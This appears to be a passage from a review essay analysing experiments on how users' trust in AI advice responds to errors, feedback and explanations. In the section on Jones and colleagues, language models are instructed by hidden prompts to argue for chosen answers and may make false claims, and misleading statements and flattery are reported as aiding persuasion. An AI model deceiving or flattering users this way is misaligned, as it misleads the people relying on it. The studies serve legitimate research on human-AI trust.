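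The slope also combines right and wrong answers. Fan and colleagues do not report separate slopes for the two, so discrimination could have changed in very different ways. In each of the table's three hypothetical examples, average trust falls from 4.57 to 4.37 and discrimination averages 0.37 over the whole session, as in the study.

| Possible change | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Discrimination |
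|---|---|---|---|
| General erosion | 4.85 → 4.65 | 4.48 → 4.28 | 0.37 → 0.37 |
| Recalibration | 4.75 → 4.75 | 4.51 → 4.25 | 0.24 → 0.50 |
| Loss of discrimination | 5.15 → 4.35 | 4.38 → 4.38 | 0.77 → −0.03 |

In the second case, participants have become twice as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and in the third they have lost the ability. Fan and colleagues could probably rule out at least one of these with the ratings they already have, by letting the slope differ between right and wrong answers. Other researchers cannot do this because the raw responses are not public.

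The decline in ratings may also be due entirely to participants getting tired or bored, or settling into using the middle of the scale. The session took about 45 minutes, and the 40 explanations amounted to several thousand words of reading. Every participant saw the same mix of 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so no group saw only right answers. If a group that saw 40 right answers showed the same decline, the misleading explanations would not be responsible for it.

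The random order partly makes up for this missing group. By the twentieth question, chance would have given some participants 13 wrong answers and others 17. Both groups would be equally tired, so if those who had seen 17 trusted the next answer less, the wrong answers would be the likely cause. Fan and colleagues report this kind of comparison only for the question immediately before.

Missing data add a smaller uncertainty. With 205 participants and 40 questions each, there should be 8,200 ratings, but the tables in the latest version of the paper contain 7,539. If participants who lost interest or trust left more late questions unrated, the true decline would be steeper than reported.

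### Runs of low ratings

The strongest apparent evidence that repeated exposure lowers trust comes from Fan and colleagues' analysis of trust after participants had "detected" several attacks in a row. Mean trust in the next answer was 4.1 after one detection and almost 2.0 after ten in a row. Fan and colleagues conclude that adversarial exposure progressively erodes trust.

The study counted a trust score of 1, 2 or 3 as detecting an attack and a score of 5, 6 or 7 as failing to detect one. It did not ask participants whether they had noticed an error. Someone who dislikes AI and gives every answer a 2 would therefore be counted as detecting every attack, even without reading the answers. Because the analysis uses low trust ratings to predict further low trust ratings, it would show a relationship even if no one's trust changed.

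Suppose half the participants are lenient raters, who give a low score on 20% of tasks, and half are harsh raters, who give one on 80%. None of them learns anything during the session. If a low score is a 2 and any other score is a 5.5, lenient raters average 4.8 and harsh raters 2.7. With 100 of each, 20 lenient and 80 harsh raters will give the first answer a low score, so harsh raters make up 80% of that group. About one lenient rater and 51 harsh raters will give low scores to all of the first three answers, so harsh raters make up 98% of that smaller group.

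| Low scores in a row | Share of harsh raters | Mean trust in the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone) | 50% | 3.75 |
| 1 | 80% | 3.12 |
| 2 | 94% | 2.82 |
| 3 | 98% | 2.73 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 2.70 |

Mean trust falls with each additional "detection", but only because lenient raters drop out of the comparison. Those who remain after three low scores would have given the same ratings at the start.

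Real participants do not divide neatly into two groups, so selection would work more gradually. The study's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much it could explain. In the model with the shared slope, lasting differences between participants have a variance of 0.888, so people's personal averages typically lie about 0.9 points from the overall mean. If each participant's ratings scattered randomly around a fixed personal average, with about as much overall variation as the study found, the next rating would average about 3.9 after one low score and 2.3 after ten in a row. The reported figures are 4.1 and almost 2.0.

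Fixed differences between raters could therefore account for most of the reported fall. This calculation is rough because it treats a seven-point scale as continuous and without a lower limit. A real decline could also contribute, but the analysis of runs can't separate the two. The far end of the curve is also based on few ratings. On the same assumptions, only about 20 ratings in the whole study would follow ten low scores in a row, and they would come from a handful of people.

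The finding that trust recovers has the same weakness. Fan and colleagues report that trust rose over runs without attacks, from 4.2 to more than 5.8 "after sustained ten exposures to benign explanations". But each participant saw only ten right answers in the session, and the chance of all ten appearing in a row in a random order of 40 questions is about one in 27 million per participant. The runs behind this result presumably consist of trust scores from 5 to 7, whether the answers were right or wrong, in which case most of the answers in them were wrong. The result would then mainly reflect participants who tend to give high trust scores, and it gives little reason to think that good explanations repair trust.

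The reported correlations between the length of a run and the next rating, −0.28 for low runs and 0.32 for high ones, have the same problem because they pool different people. In a better test, researchers would ask participants separately whether they thought an answer was wrong and how much they trusted it. They could then compare each person's ratings before and after that person noticed an error, which is necessary for measuring desensitisation.

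### Trust in AI before and after

Fan and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted AI in general, before and after the 40 questions. Participants spent half an hour or more on the questions with an assistant that was wrong three times out of four. At least 62% gave the same answer about trust both times. Another 10.1% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and 10.9% moved from "neutral" to "somewhat trust". Fan and colleagues describe the second group as the smaller one, but it is slightly larger. If these were the only changes, average trust in AI would have stayed almost the same.

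This does not necessarily mean that participants were indifferent to errors. The question was about AI in general, and most participants presumably had other experience of it. Without ground-truth feedback, participants who missed most of the errors may also have counted them as successes. Fan and colleagues similarly suggest that people whose trust rose may have found some of the misleading explanations credible or consistent with what they already expected.

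## Experiments that give or withhold the correct answer

Trust fell slightly in the forty-task study, but participants apparently never learned which answers were right, so the result doesn't show how they would have acted if they had. Jones and colleagues tested the effect of knowing the answers directly by giving some people the correct answer after each conversation with an AI assistant and withholding it from others. They then measured how readily each group followed the assistant on a final question.

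### Five conversations with an assistant

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to say when it reaches half its day-ten size. The correct answer is day nine, but day five is tempting. Participants in the first two experiments got 49% of the questions right, no better than guessing.

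Each participant then discussed five of these questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The advisor was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 in three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers used a hidden prompt to instruct the model to argue as effectively as it could for an answer they had chosen, and allowed it to make false claims. Participants knew only that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

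The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. A helpful assistant argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed one in two, and an unhelpful one in none. The researchers chose two questions that the participant had answered confidently and correctly, and two that the participant had answered confidently but wrongly. Every assistant agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. A helpful assistant therefore supported the two correct answers and argued against the two wrong ones, while an unhelpful assistant did the opposite. In the fifth and final conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant.

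Both outcome measures concern reliance. The persuasion rate is the share of participants who finally chose the assistant's answer. Confidence change is how far their confidence moved towards that answer, on a scale where going from complete certainty in one option to complete certainty in the other counts as 100 points. Someone who goes from 20% sure of one option to 70% sure of the other has moved 45 points.

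People who are unsure sometimes change their answer by chance. The researchers allowed for this with a chance switching rate of (1 − confidence) ÷ 2, so someone with no confidence would switch half the time. The table shows the persuasion rate in the final conversation with a language model.

| Experiment | Final question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
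| 2 | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Participant confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Participant confident, right half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

### What users learned from feedback

The 123 psychology students in Experiment 1 were told the correct answer after every conversation, and they adjusted quickly. Over the first conversations in which the assistant disagreed with them, the persuasion rate rose from 80% to 95% for the helpful assistant and fell from 56% to 35% for the unhelpful one. On the final question, the helpful assistant was clearly more persuasive than the unhelpful one on both measures. The mixed assistant fell in between, but its differences from the other two were less certain.

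The unhelpful assistant still persuaded 61% of its users after four exposed errors, well above the chance rate of about 40%. They were unsure about the final question, with an average confidence of only 21%, so they had little basis for disputing the assistant's argument.

This recalibration was limited, because participants learned how much to trust the assistant overall but not which of its answers to trust. When the helpful assistant argued for a wrong answer on the final question, 96% of participants adopted it. Across all three groups, wrong final answers persuaded 82% of participants and right ones 76%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

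Only the mixed assistant's record gave users a reason to judge each answer separately. It persuaded 71% of the participants who received a wrong final answer and, by subtraction, about 87% of those who received a right one. Users may have been telling right answers from wrong ones, but each group had only about twenty people.

### What happened without feedback

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback. The assistant's record made no visible difference in the final conversation, where the persuasion rate was 90% for the helpful assistant and 89% for the unhelpful one. The persuasion rate also did not change systematically over the opening conversations. Trust seems not to have changed, at least over five conversations.

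The two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 removed this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder. The final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

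Both comparisons in Jones and colleagues' abstract come from this experiment. With feedback, the helpful assistant talked 67% of participants out of their correct answer and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. This second difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.35), so it doesn't show that a bad record makes an assistant more persuasive. With about fifty people in each group, the unhelpful assistant's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 points above the helpful one's to 10 points below it. The experiment therefore rules out anything like the 46-point gap seen with feedback, but participants may still have learned a little without it.

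Feedback also did some harm. It cut the unhelpful assistant's persuasion rate from 48% to 21%, but it raised the helpful assistant's rate from 38% to 67% when that assistant was arguing for a false answer. Users who had seen it proved right four times gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. When an assistant is usually right, confirmed successes may make its occasional errors more dangerous.

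### Errors that users noticed but did not hold against the assistant

Participants without feedback could still recognize bad arguments to some extent. In the opening conversations of Experiment 2, when the assistant disagreed with them, the helpful one persuaded them 83% of the time and the unhelpful one 53%. The gap was present in the first conversation, so it probably reflects the quality of the arguments more than accumulated trust. Participants later rated how often the assistant had said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the helpful one 3.0 and the unhelpful one 4.0. Yet those who had resisted the unhelpful assistant earlier were just as likely to follow it at the end.

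Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. A more mundane explanation is that the design showed participants few apparent failures. Two of the unhelpful assistant's four errors agreed with mistakes the participant had already made, and would have looked like successes. Participants rejected the other two about half the time, so on average they saw roughly one failure and three apparent successes. Under the Beta–Bernoulli rule (with the same starting values as before), their estimate of the assistant's accuracy would be only about four points lower than for the helpful assistant. The experiment was too small to detect such a difference.

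In Experiment 3, however, the advantage of true answers over false ones grew from one conversation to the next during the opening conversations without feedback, which suggests that users may have been slowly working out which kind of assistant they had. But this advantage did not grow in Experiment 2, and in Experiment 3 it had disappeared by the final question. The groups were also small, with only 18 cases of disagreement in the fourth conversation for the helpful assistant.

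### How much confidence protects users

Without feedback, assistants reversed 89% of the final answers that participants were unsure about (Experiment 2) and 44% of those they were confident about (Experiment 3). The difference between these figures is somewhat larger or smaller than the effect of confidence alone, because the assistant was right half the time in Experiment 2 and never in Experiment 3. A pooled analysis of first and final conversations with language models avoids this problem by separating participants who were initially right from those who were initially wrong.

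| Participant's first answer | Persuasion rate at 50% confidence | Persuasion rate at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | 83% | 77% |

Confidence mainly protected people who were right. The assistant could move people who were 50% confident away from the truth as easily as towards it. People usually consult an assistant because they don't know the answer, so the woman asking about ibuprofen was presumably even less confident than that.

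Confidence is also a poor sign of knowledge on puzzles like these. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were somewhat more accurate, but they were no harder to persuade. Enjoying effortful thinking did help, but only by about four percentage points for a typical difference between people.

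### Bare hints and human advisors

Half the participants in Experiment 3 saw only a single line in which the assistant stated its answer without giving a reason, instead of having a conversation. These hints persuaded 17% of them on the final question, compared with 42% of those who had conversations. With feedback, a helpful source of hints persuaded 25% and an unhelpful one 6%, so users could learn from a track record without explanations. Jones and colleagues found no clear evidence that conversation made this learning stronger or weaker. It may simply have made both helpful and unhelpful assistants more persuasive.

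Conversations were more persuasive than bare hints, and the increase was larger for true answers than for false ones. In the opening trials without feedback, bare hints persuaded participants who disagreed with them 25% of the time when true and 32% when false. For conversations, the rates were 81% and 48%. Danry and colleagues had also found that written explanations made false answers more persuasive. Participants felt confident about all of these opening questions, so it would be rash to expect the same advantage for true answers where users know little.

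When the researchers coded what the assistants wrote, misleading statements and flattery were both associated with greater success in persuading people. But misleading statements rarely appeared without an outright falsehood nearby. The assistants may also have flattered people because those people were already starting to agree.

In Experiment 4, people replaced some of the language models as advisors. The participants were adults recruited online, all of them received feedback, and every advisor was either helpful or mixed. Across all conversations, language models persuaded participants 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. On the final question, language models persuaded 90% of the time after a helpful record and 55% after a mixed one, while a helpful record made little difference for human advisors (51% against 45%).

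The human advisors were other participants whom the researchers had told to defend a randomly chosen answer, and many knew nothing useful about the question. When defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Participants were not told which kind of advisor they had, and about half of those with a human advisor believed it was an AI. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people prefer machines to people as advisors, or of how they would weigh an assistant's advice against a pharmacist's.

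### Whether reliance grows

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models "starts high and is lost rather than gained". In the first conversation of Experiment 4, the model persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with. After four confirmed successes, it persuaded 90%, which is not a significant increase. In Experiment 2, reliance without feedback was high throughout.

The claim that reliance starts high is well supported, but the claim that it does not grow is weaker because a rate of 83% cannot rise very far. The researchers also acknowledge that the comparison in Experiment 4 was uneven, since about 80% of the answers in the first conversations were true but only half of those in the final ones were. When they compared conversations in which the answer was equally likely to be true or false, a helpful record raised the persuasion rate from 74% to 90%. This increase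 was barely significant, and it was not significant under another reasonable method of comparison. The jump from 38% to 67% in Experiment 3 also suggests that confirmed successes can build reliance when it starts low enough to rise.

The assistants' behavior also changed over the session. When defending a false answer, they gave it up in 1.9% of first conversations and 13.3% of fifth ones, perhaps because language models follow their instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. Once an assistant had conceded, it rarely persuaded anyone. Some of the users' resistance late in the session may therefore be due to these concessions rather than to anything users had learned.

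All of this happened within a single session, and participants earned nothing for correct answers. The finding that people fail to calibrate without feedback rests only on students at one US university, because everyone in the online sample received feedback. That feedback was also unusually good, since the screen immediately gave a definitive correct answer. The woman on warfarin, by contrast, might get a stomach ache a week later and attribute it to something she ate. Jones and colleagues point out that users who have hundreds of conversations over months could behave quite differently.

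### Agreement as a substitute for the correct answer

Without feedback, users can still compare an assistant's answers with their own. Lu and Yin (2021) studied this in three randomised experiments, reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. When participants had no information about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them when they felt confident. The effect of this agreement changed once they learned how well the model performed overall, and it also depended on how confident they were when the model disagreed with them.

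In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) independently varied how often advisors agreed with participants and how often they were right. Without feedback, participants' stated trust in an advisor depended on how often it agreed with them, not how often it was right, though both affected how much its advice changed their confidence. Agreement swayed even participants who received feedback to some extent.

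This habit makes some sense. Suppose a user would answer a share *u* of two-option questions correctly without help, and an assistant answers a share *a* correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on a share *ua* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*) of the questions, because both are right or both are wrong.

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with an assistant that is right 90% of the time | Agreement with one that is right 25% of the time |
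|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 30% |
| 66% | 63% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 60% |

Knowledgeable users can easily tell the assistants apart, users who are guessing cannot, and users with a firm misconception will prefer the worse assistant.

Jones and colleagues deliberately made every assistant agree with the participant in exactly half of the opening conversations, so that participants could not use agreement to judge an assistant's accuracy. They acknowledge that this may be why participants learned so little without feedback. The results may therefore underestimate how much users who know their subject would learn without it. On these questions, though, agreement would not have helped much anyway. Participants were right about only 55% of the answers they felt at least 90% sure of, so even on those questions a perfect assistant would have agreed with them 55% of the time and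 a consistently wrong one 45%.

People who get no feedback might still judge an advisor by other clues. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which participants estimated the dates of historical events and learned something about their advisors' quality without feedback. An advisor who dates the US Constitution to 1450 clearly knows little about it, and one who gives a very wide range of years is clearly unsure. A yes-or-no answer reveals much less, and a fluent explanation can make an implausible answer look reasonable.

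Misleading explanations can also make users' own answers a less reliable check on the assistant. In these experiments, participants committed to an answer before seeing any advice, but a user who reads the assistant's reasons first may base her opinion on them and then take the resulting agreement as evidence that the assistant is right.

### Advice that gets worse and then recovers

In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people at Paderborn University and online judged 216 pictures with the help of a supposed AI. Some sorted abstract shapes into two types by rules they had to work out, and others decided whether images were real or computer-generated. Participants had already judged the same pictures without help in an earlier session. The advice was only a label, so the study concerns repeated wrong advice rather than misleading explanations.

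The researchers set the accuracy of the advice at about 90% for the first three blocks of 24 pictures. It then dropped to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks, and returned to 90% for the last three. Participants in the shape task were told during practice whether their decisions were right, but the procedure included no such feedback once the advice began, so they had to rely on their own judgement of the pictures to notice the errors.

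Participants were moderately good at judging whether the advice was right. The paper's counts imply that they were right about 66% of the time without help and 79% with it, almost exactly the accuracy of the advice itself. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 66% to 86%, while wrong advice lowered it from 67% to 55%. Still, they followed the advice selectively. When it differed from their earlier answer, they switched to it 74% of the time if it was right and 35% if it was wrong. Part of this difference may come from pictures where their first answer was only a guess.

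Participants rated their trust five times. According to the paper's results, discussion and conclusion, trust fell and distrust rose after the advice got worse, and neither recovered when the advice improved. According to the abstract, however, trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse. In Paderborn University's press release *AI study shows*, Peters also describes a fall in trust, so trust probably fell. The statistics leave a little doubt because the estimate comparing the third trust rating with the first two is positive, which would normally mean a rise. The ratings of how much participants used the advice show the same mismatch between the estimate's sign and the written description, so the analysis may have reversed the scale.

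If trust did fall, participants noticed the decline in the advice's quality without feedback, which seems to conflict with the results of Jones and colleagues. How often participants agreed with the advice could explain the difference. With their own accuracy at 66%, they would privately have agreed with it on about 15 of the 24 pictures in a good block and fewer than 12 in the worst one. This may also explain why their trust did not change substantially after the first drop in quality, from 90% to 75%, which would have reduced agreement by only about one picture per block. This explanation fits Peters and Scharlau's suggestion that trust falls only after longer exposure to errors or once errors become frequent enough.

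Once the advice was good again, participants went back to relying on it, although their trust apparently did not recover. They performed as well with it as they had at the start and reported using it about as much as before.

The researchers also tested whether an instruction to be sceptical would help. All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors. Half also read that some errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This group accepted 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the right advice, compared with 46% and 86% in the other group.

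If the instruction had any effect, it was a slight general erosion of trust. Participants who read it gained slightly less from correct advice and did not clearly lose less from wrong advice. The instruction seemed to help in only one of the study's four sub-experiments. Participants read it before the task began and may have forgotten it over the 216 pictures. It also gave them no new way to tell which advice was wrong.

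## Experiments in which users see the AI succeed and fail

When participants learn after every answer whether the AI was right, researchers can measure how far an error lowers trust and for how long. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that trust can fall steeply, and that people judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human adviser's. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, point out that other researchers have instead found that people favour algorithms over human judgement. The effect of visible errors may therefore vary between settings.

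### Confidently wrong answers

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind, which used a betting game. On each of 60 questions, participants saw a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence score. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned whether it was. The questions had invented premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers and had to rely on the confidence score.

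The system's confidence score was normally a good guide to whether its answer was right. The system was right 70% of the time, with 45% to 85% confidence when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. Someone who had learned this pattern could judge about 91% of the answers correctly, and participants who saw only such questions judged 89% correctly. Another group saw ten of these questions, then five that the system answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more normal ones. The five errors lowered this group's bets by about 1.4 cents.

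Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested underconfidence by having the system give five right answers with at most 40% confidence. This lowered bets less than overconfidence did, but reduced later earnings almost as much. Participants earned 5.2 cents per question if they saw no misleading scores, 4.2 after the underconfident answers and 4.0 after the overconfident ones.

Further groups saw between one and nine confident errors.

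| Confident errors | Change in bets (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Correct decisions after question 40 | Later earnings per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8 | 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.4 | 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 82% | 5.0 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.3 | 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.8 | 84% | 2.9 |

After five errors, participants eventually judged the answers almost as well as people who had seen none (90% against 92%), but they still bet 1.5 cents less. Some of this caution was reasonable. By the last question, they would have seen roughly 29 right answers and five wrong ones with confidence above 55%, while the group without misleading scores had seen no wrong answers at that confidence. The lower bets therefore don't establish that people overreacted.

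Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that five such errors are enough to affect trust in the long term, but their average session lasted under seven minutes. Pareek and colleagues (2024) note that better accuracy often fails to restore trust fully, and that users first have to notice the improvement.

The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust, because participants bet on their own decisions, not on the system. Someone who had come to expect confident answers to be wrong could bet heavily against them. This may be why participants who had seen nine errors bet slightly more than those who had seen five, but earned much less. They must have lost more of their bets, perhaps because they kept betting against confident answers after these had become reliable again.

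### Distrust of other kinds of question

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether users who see an AI make errors on one kind of question also trust it less on another. They mixed trivia and mathematics questions and inserted confident errors into only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants learned which questions to distrust more, but their bets also fell over half as much on questions where the system had given them no new reason for doubt.

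Biswas and colleagues found a similar link between tasks. Their 240 participants used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, with ten answers in each task. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher than others did at the end of one task tended to rate it three to four points higher at the start of the next. This may be partly because some people rate everything generously. The betting game is better evidence that distrust itself spreads, because the researchers chose where the errors fell.

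Whether this spread is a mistake depends on whether the same fault affects both kinds of answer.

### Reported beliefs that do not move

Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues chose whether to use each answer, learned whether it was right, and then used a 0-to-100 slider to report how accurate they expected the AI to be. Of the 7,200 reports, 67.3% did not change and another 9.1% changed by less than five points.

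In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in reports with the changes the Beta–Bernoulli rule implies. A slope of 1 would mean that reports changed as much as the rule implies, and a slope of 0 would mean that they did not respond at all. The overall slope was 0.494. It rose to 0.682 when the researchers removed the series of reports that a "no change" model described best. Among only the reports that changed, it was 0.949.

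Participants may have learned something even in the two-thirds of cases where they left the slider still, and the changes they did report may be larger than what they learned from the latest answer. Suppose a first success raises a user's expectation from 70% to 73%, as in the earlier example. If she thinks in round tens, she may leave the slider at 70. After several more successes she may move it to 80 in one step, which is far more than the latest answer justifies. Biswas and colleagues therefore treat 0.949 as a description of the data and not as a learning rate. They list fatigue and a lack of interest in reporting small changes as other reasons for a still slider.

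Some participants probably learned too little. Those who never moved the slider in 30 trials received feedback that was, on average, as surprising as everyone else's. Their final reports were off by an average of 29.5 points, compared with 21.1 for the others, although both groups had started about equally wrong.

Users also changed their reports more often at the beginning of a task. About 37% of reports changed after each of the first three answers, and between 29% and 33% after later ones. The rule could explain this drop without users growing indifferent to feedback, because each new answer changes the expectation by less, so more of the later changes would be too small for a user to report.

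### More errors and harder tasks

Anthis and colleagues measured reliance by how much people would pay to use an AI tool. Their 577 participants watched it draw ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where they would earn 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules gave them a reason to bid what they thought this was worth, and they did not see the new results until the end.

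The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Both decreases were statistically significant in the planned one-sided tests, but the second would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

If the tool's record was a fair guide to its future success, the chance to use it was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. Bids fell by only six cents, though the tool's value fell by twenty. Participants undervalued the tool most when it had made only one mistake, which fits algorithm aversion, but each further error lowered bids much less than it should have. Low bids could also reflect a dislike of risk, or participants' doubts about the instructions they had to write themselves. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether people judge errors more harshly when a machine makes them.

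Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to do more damage because they would be more surprising. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them slightly more. An AI's failure at a simple task may therefore change what people think of AI without much changing how they use it, at least when they have just seen a summary of the tool's results.

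A longer record of accurate advice can raise trust. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, asked participants to estimate the jail sentences in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Trust and reliance were higher when the model was more accurate. Trust grew over the session when the model was accurate, and reliance did not decline. Human-like explanations increased reliance compared with abstract ones, but only for the accurate model. Trust in one case was related to trust in earlier ones, so participants were not judging each piece of advice independently.

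### When an error comes and how serious it is

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied the timing and severity of a single error. Their 364 participants imagined screening images for either military threats or content harmful to children. The AI classified 14 images and, for most participants, wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. The error came first, last or at a random point, and other people had rated it as severe or mild. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5.

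Trust averaged 3.03 in the severe groups and 3.27 in the mild ones. This difference understates the effect of severity, because both averages include people who saw no error. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe error in the last image, compared with 3.35 after a mild error there. In the military task, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than among participants who saw no error.

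Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors are especially damaging, but the evidence that timing matters is weak. Across both levels of severity, trust averaged 3.11 after an error in the first image and 3.01 after one in the last. For the military task, they list significant differences between a severe final error and mild or no errors, but not between a severe final error and an earlier severe one. The difference between the two tasks is also uncertain. In the social media task, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.55 points, which was not significant, but each of the experiment's 16 groups had only about 23 people. The choice of task also had no significant overall effect.

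Other work suggests that early errors matter more than later ones. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a short project summary without figures, says users are likely to lose trust after early errors but generally forgive later ones. Patricia Kahr found in her dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), that some initial experiences can anchor people's behaviour and leave them relying on an AI too much or too little for a time.

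These findings may be compatible. A mistake on the first image can affect every later decision, but 13 correct classifications follow it before the final rating. Over such a sequence, one participant's opinion changed from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". The effect of a mistake on the last image has no time to fade before the rating, although it might fade if the participant saw 13 more images. To find out whether early or late errors reduce trust more overall, researchers would have to measure trust throughout the experiment.

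### Pharmacists and nurses

Kim and colleagues had their 50 pharmacists rate their trust in the AI after each of 100 prescriptions under each form of assistance. In one form, the AI gave its verdict before the pharmacist decided. In the other, it gave a verdict only if it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. They report that trust fell most, by 18 points out of 100, when a pharmacist correctly accepted a prescription and the AI wrongly objected. Trust fell by 16 points when the AI gave the same kind of wrong verdict in advance. They suggest that a false alarm is particularly noticeable when it contradicts a correct decision.

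However, the labels for false objections and false approvals may be swapped in their results. The study's design included 16 false objections and five false approvals in every 100 prescriptions, so 50 pharmacists should have met about 800 false objections. But the results table contains between 76 and 90 observations of false objections for each form of assistance, and about 800 of false approvals. If the labels are swapped, the largest falls came when the AI approved the wrong drug, which is also the more dangerous mistake.

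In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) studied 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant assessed 21 short fictional cases that came with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it from 1 to 7 on trust, transparency and their likelihood of acting on it. They learned whether it was correct only after rating it.

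Participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on average than right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They rejected about one in six of the right ones, or 13% if unrecorded decisions don't count as rejections. This gap in ratings did not clearly change over the session, so there is no good evidence that feedback helped participants tell right advice from wrong. The gap was larger among participants with over ten years' experience and smaller in cases that participants found difficult, although Choudhury and colleagues treat both results as exploratory.

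Across all participants, ratings fell by an average of 0.027 points per case, or about half a point over the session. This average does not match the trend in either of the study's two series of cases.

| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, first case | 5.04 | 4.80 |
| Mean rating, fifth case (first wrong recommendation) | 3.56 | 3.54 |
| Mean rating, last case | 3.21 | 4.32 |
| Change per case, from the researchers' model | −0.056 | +0.004 |
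| Wrong recommendations accepted | 49% | 51% |

Trust fell by about 1.1 points over series A and did not change in series B. The two series used different cases and, after the eighth case, presented right and wrong recommendations in a different order. Participants in series B also had a 45-second limit and were more experienced (74% had worked for over ten years, compared with 38% in series A). Choudhury and colleagues therefore can't say which difference explains the results. A study that used only one of the series might have concluded that errors erode trust or that they leave it intact, depending on the series.

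Ratings dropped at the fifth case, before participants learned that its recommendation was wrong. All earlier recommendations had been correct, so participants were responding to the content of the new one or to the difficulty of the case, not to a revealed error. Although ratings fell in only one series, participants accepted about half of the wrong recommendations in both.

### Whether later errors count for less

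None of these experiments tests desensitisation directly, which would mean comparing the effect of the first error a user notices with the effect of later ones, while allowing for what the user has already learned. Freel and colleagues showed each person at most one error. Anthis and colleagues showed every group at least one, so their experiment can't measure the effect of the first. Raising the number of errors from one to three lowered bids by three cents, and raising it from three to five lowered them by another two, but the one-cent difference is well within the margin of error.

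In the betting game, a single confident error lowered bets by 0.5 cents, though this effect was uncertain, and nine errors lowered them by 0.9 cents, or 0.1 cents each. The smaller drop per error may not show that later errors lowered trust less, because participants who expected more wrong answers could bet on judging them correctly. Their bets would then recover even if each error continued to lower their trust in the system.

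Kim and colleagues came closest to testing for desensitisation, because they measured pharmacists' trust before and after each revealed error. The fall in trust shrank by 0.4 points with each error. If the count of errors restarted with each set of 100 prescriptions, which contained about 21 errors, the fall would have shrunk from roughly 20 points at the first error to 12 at the last, or by 40%. Under the Beta–Bernoulli rule with the usual starting values, a user who gives every error full weight would react over 80% less to the last error than to the first. The pharmacists' reactions therefore faded more slowly than ordinary learning would produce, which does not support desensitisation.

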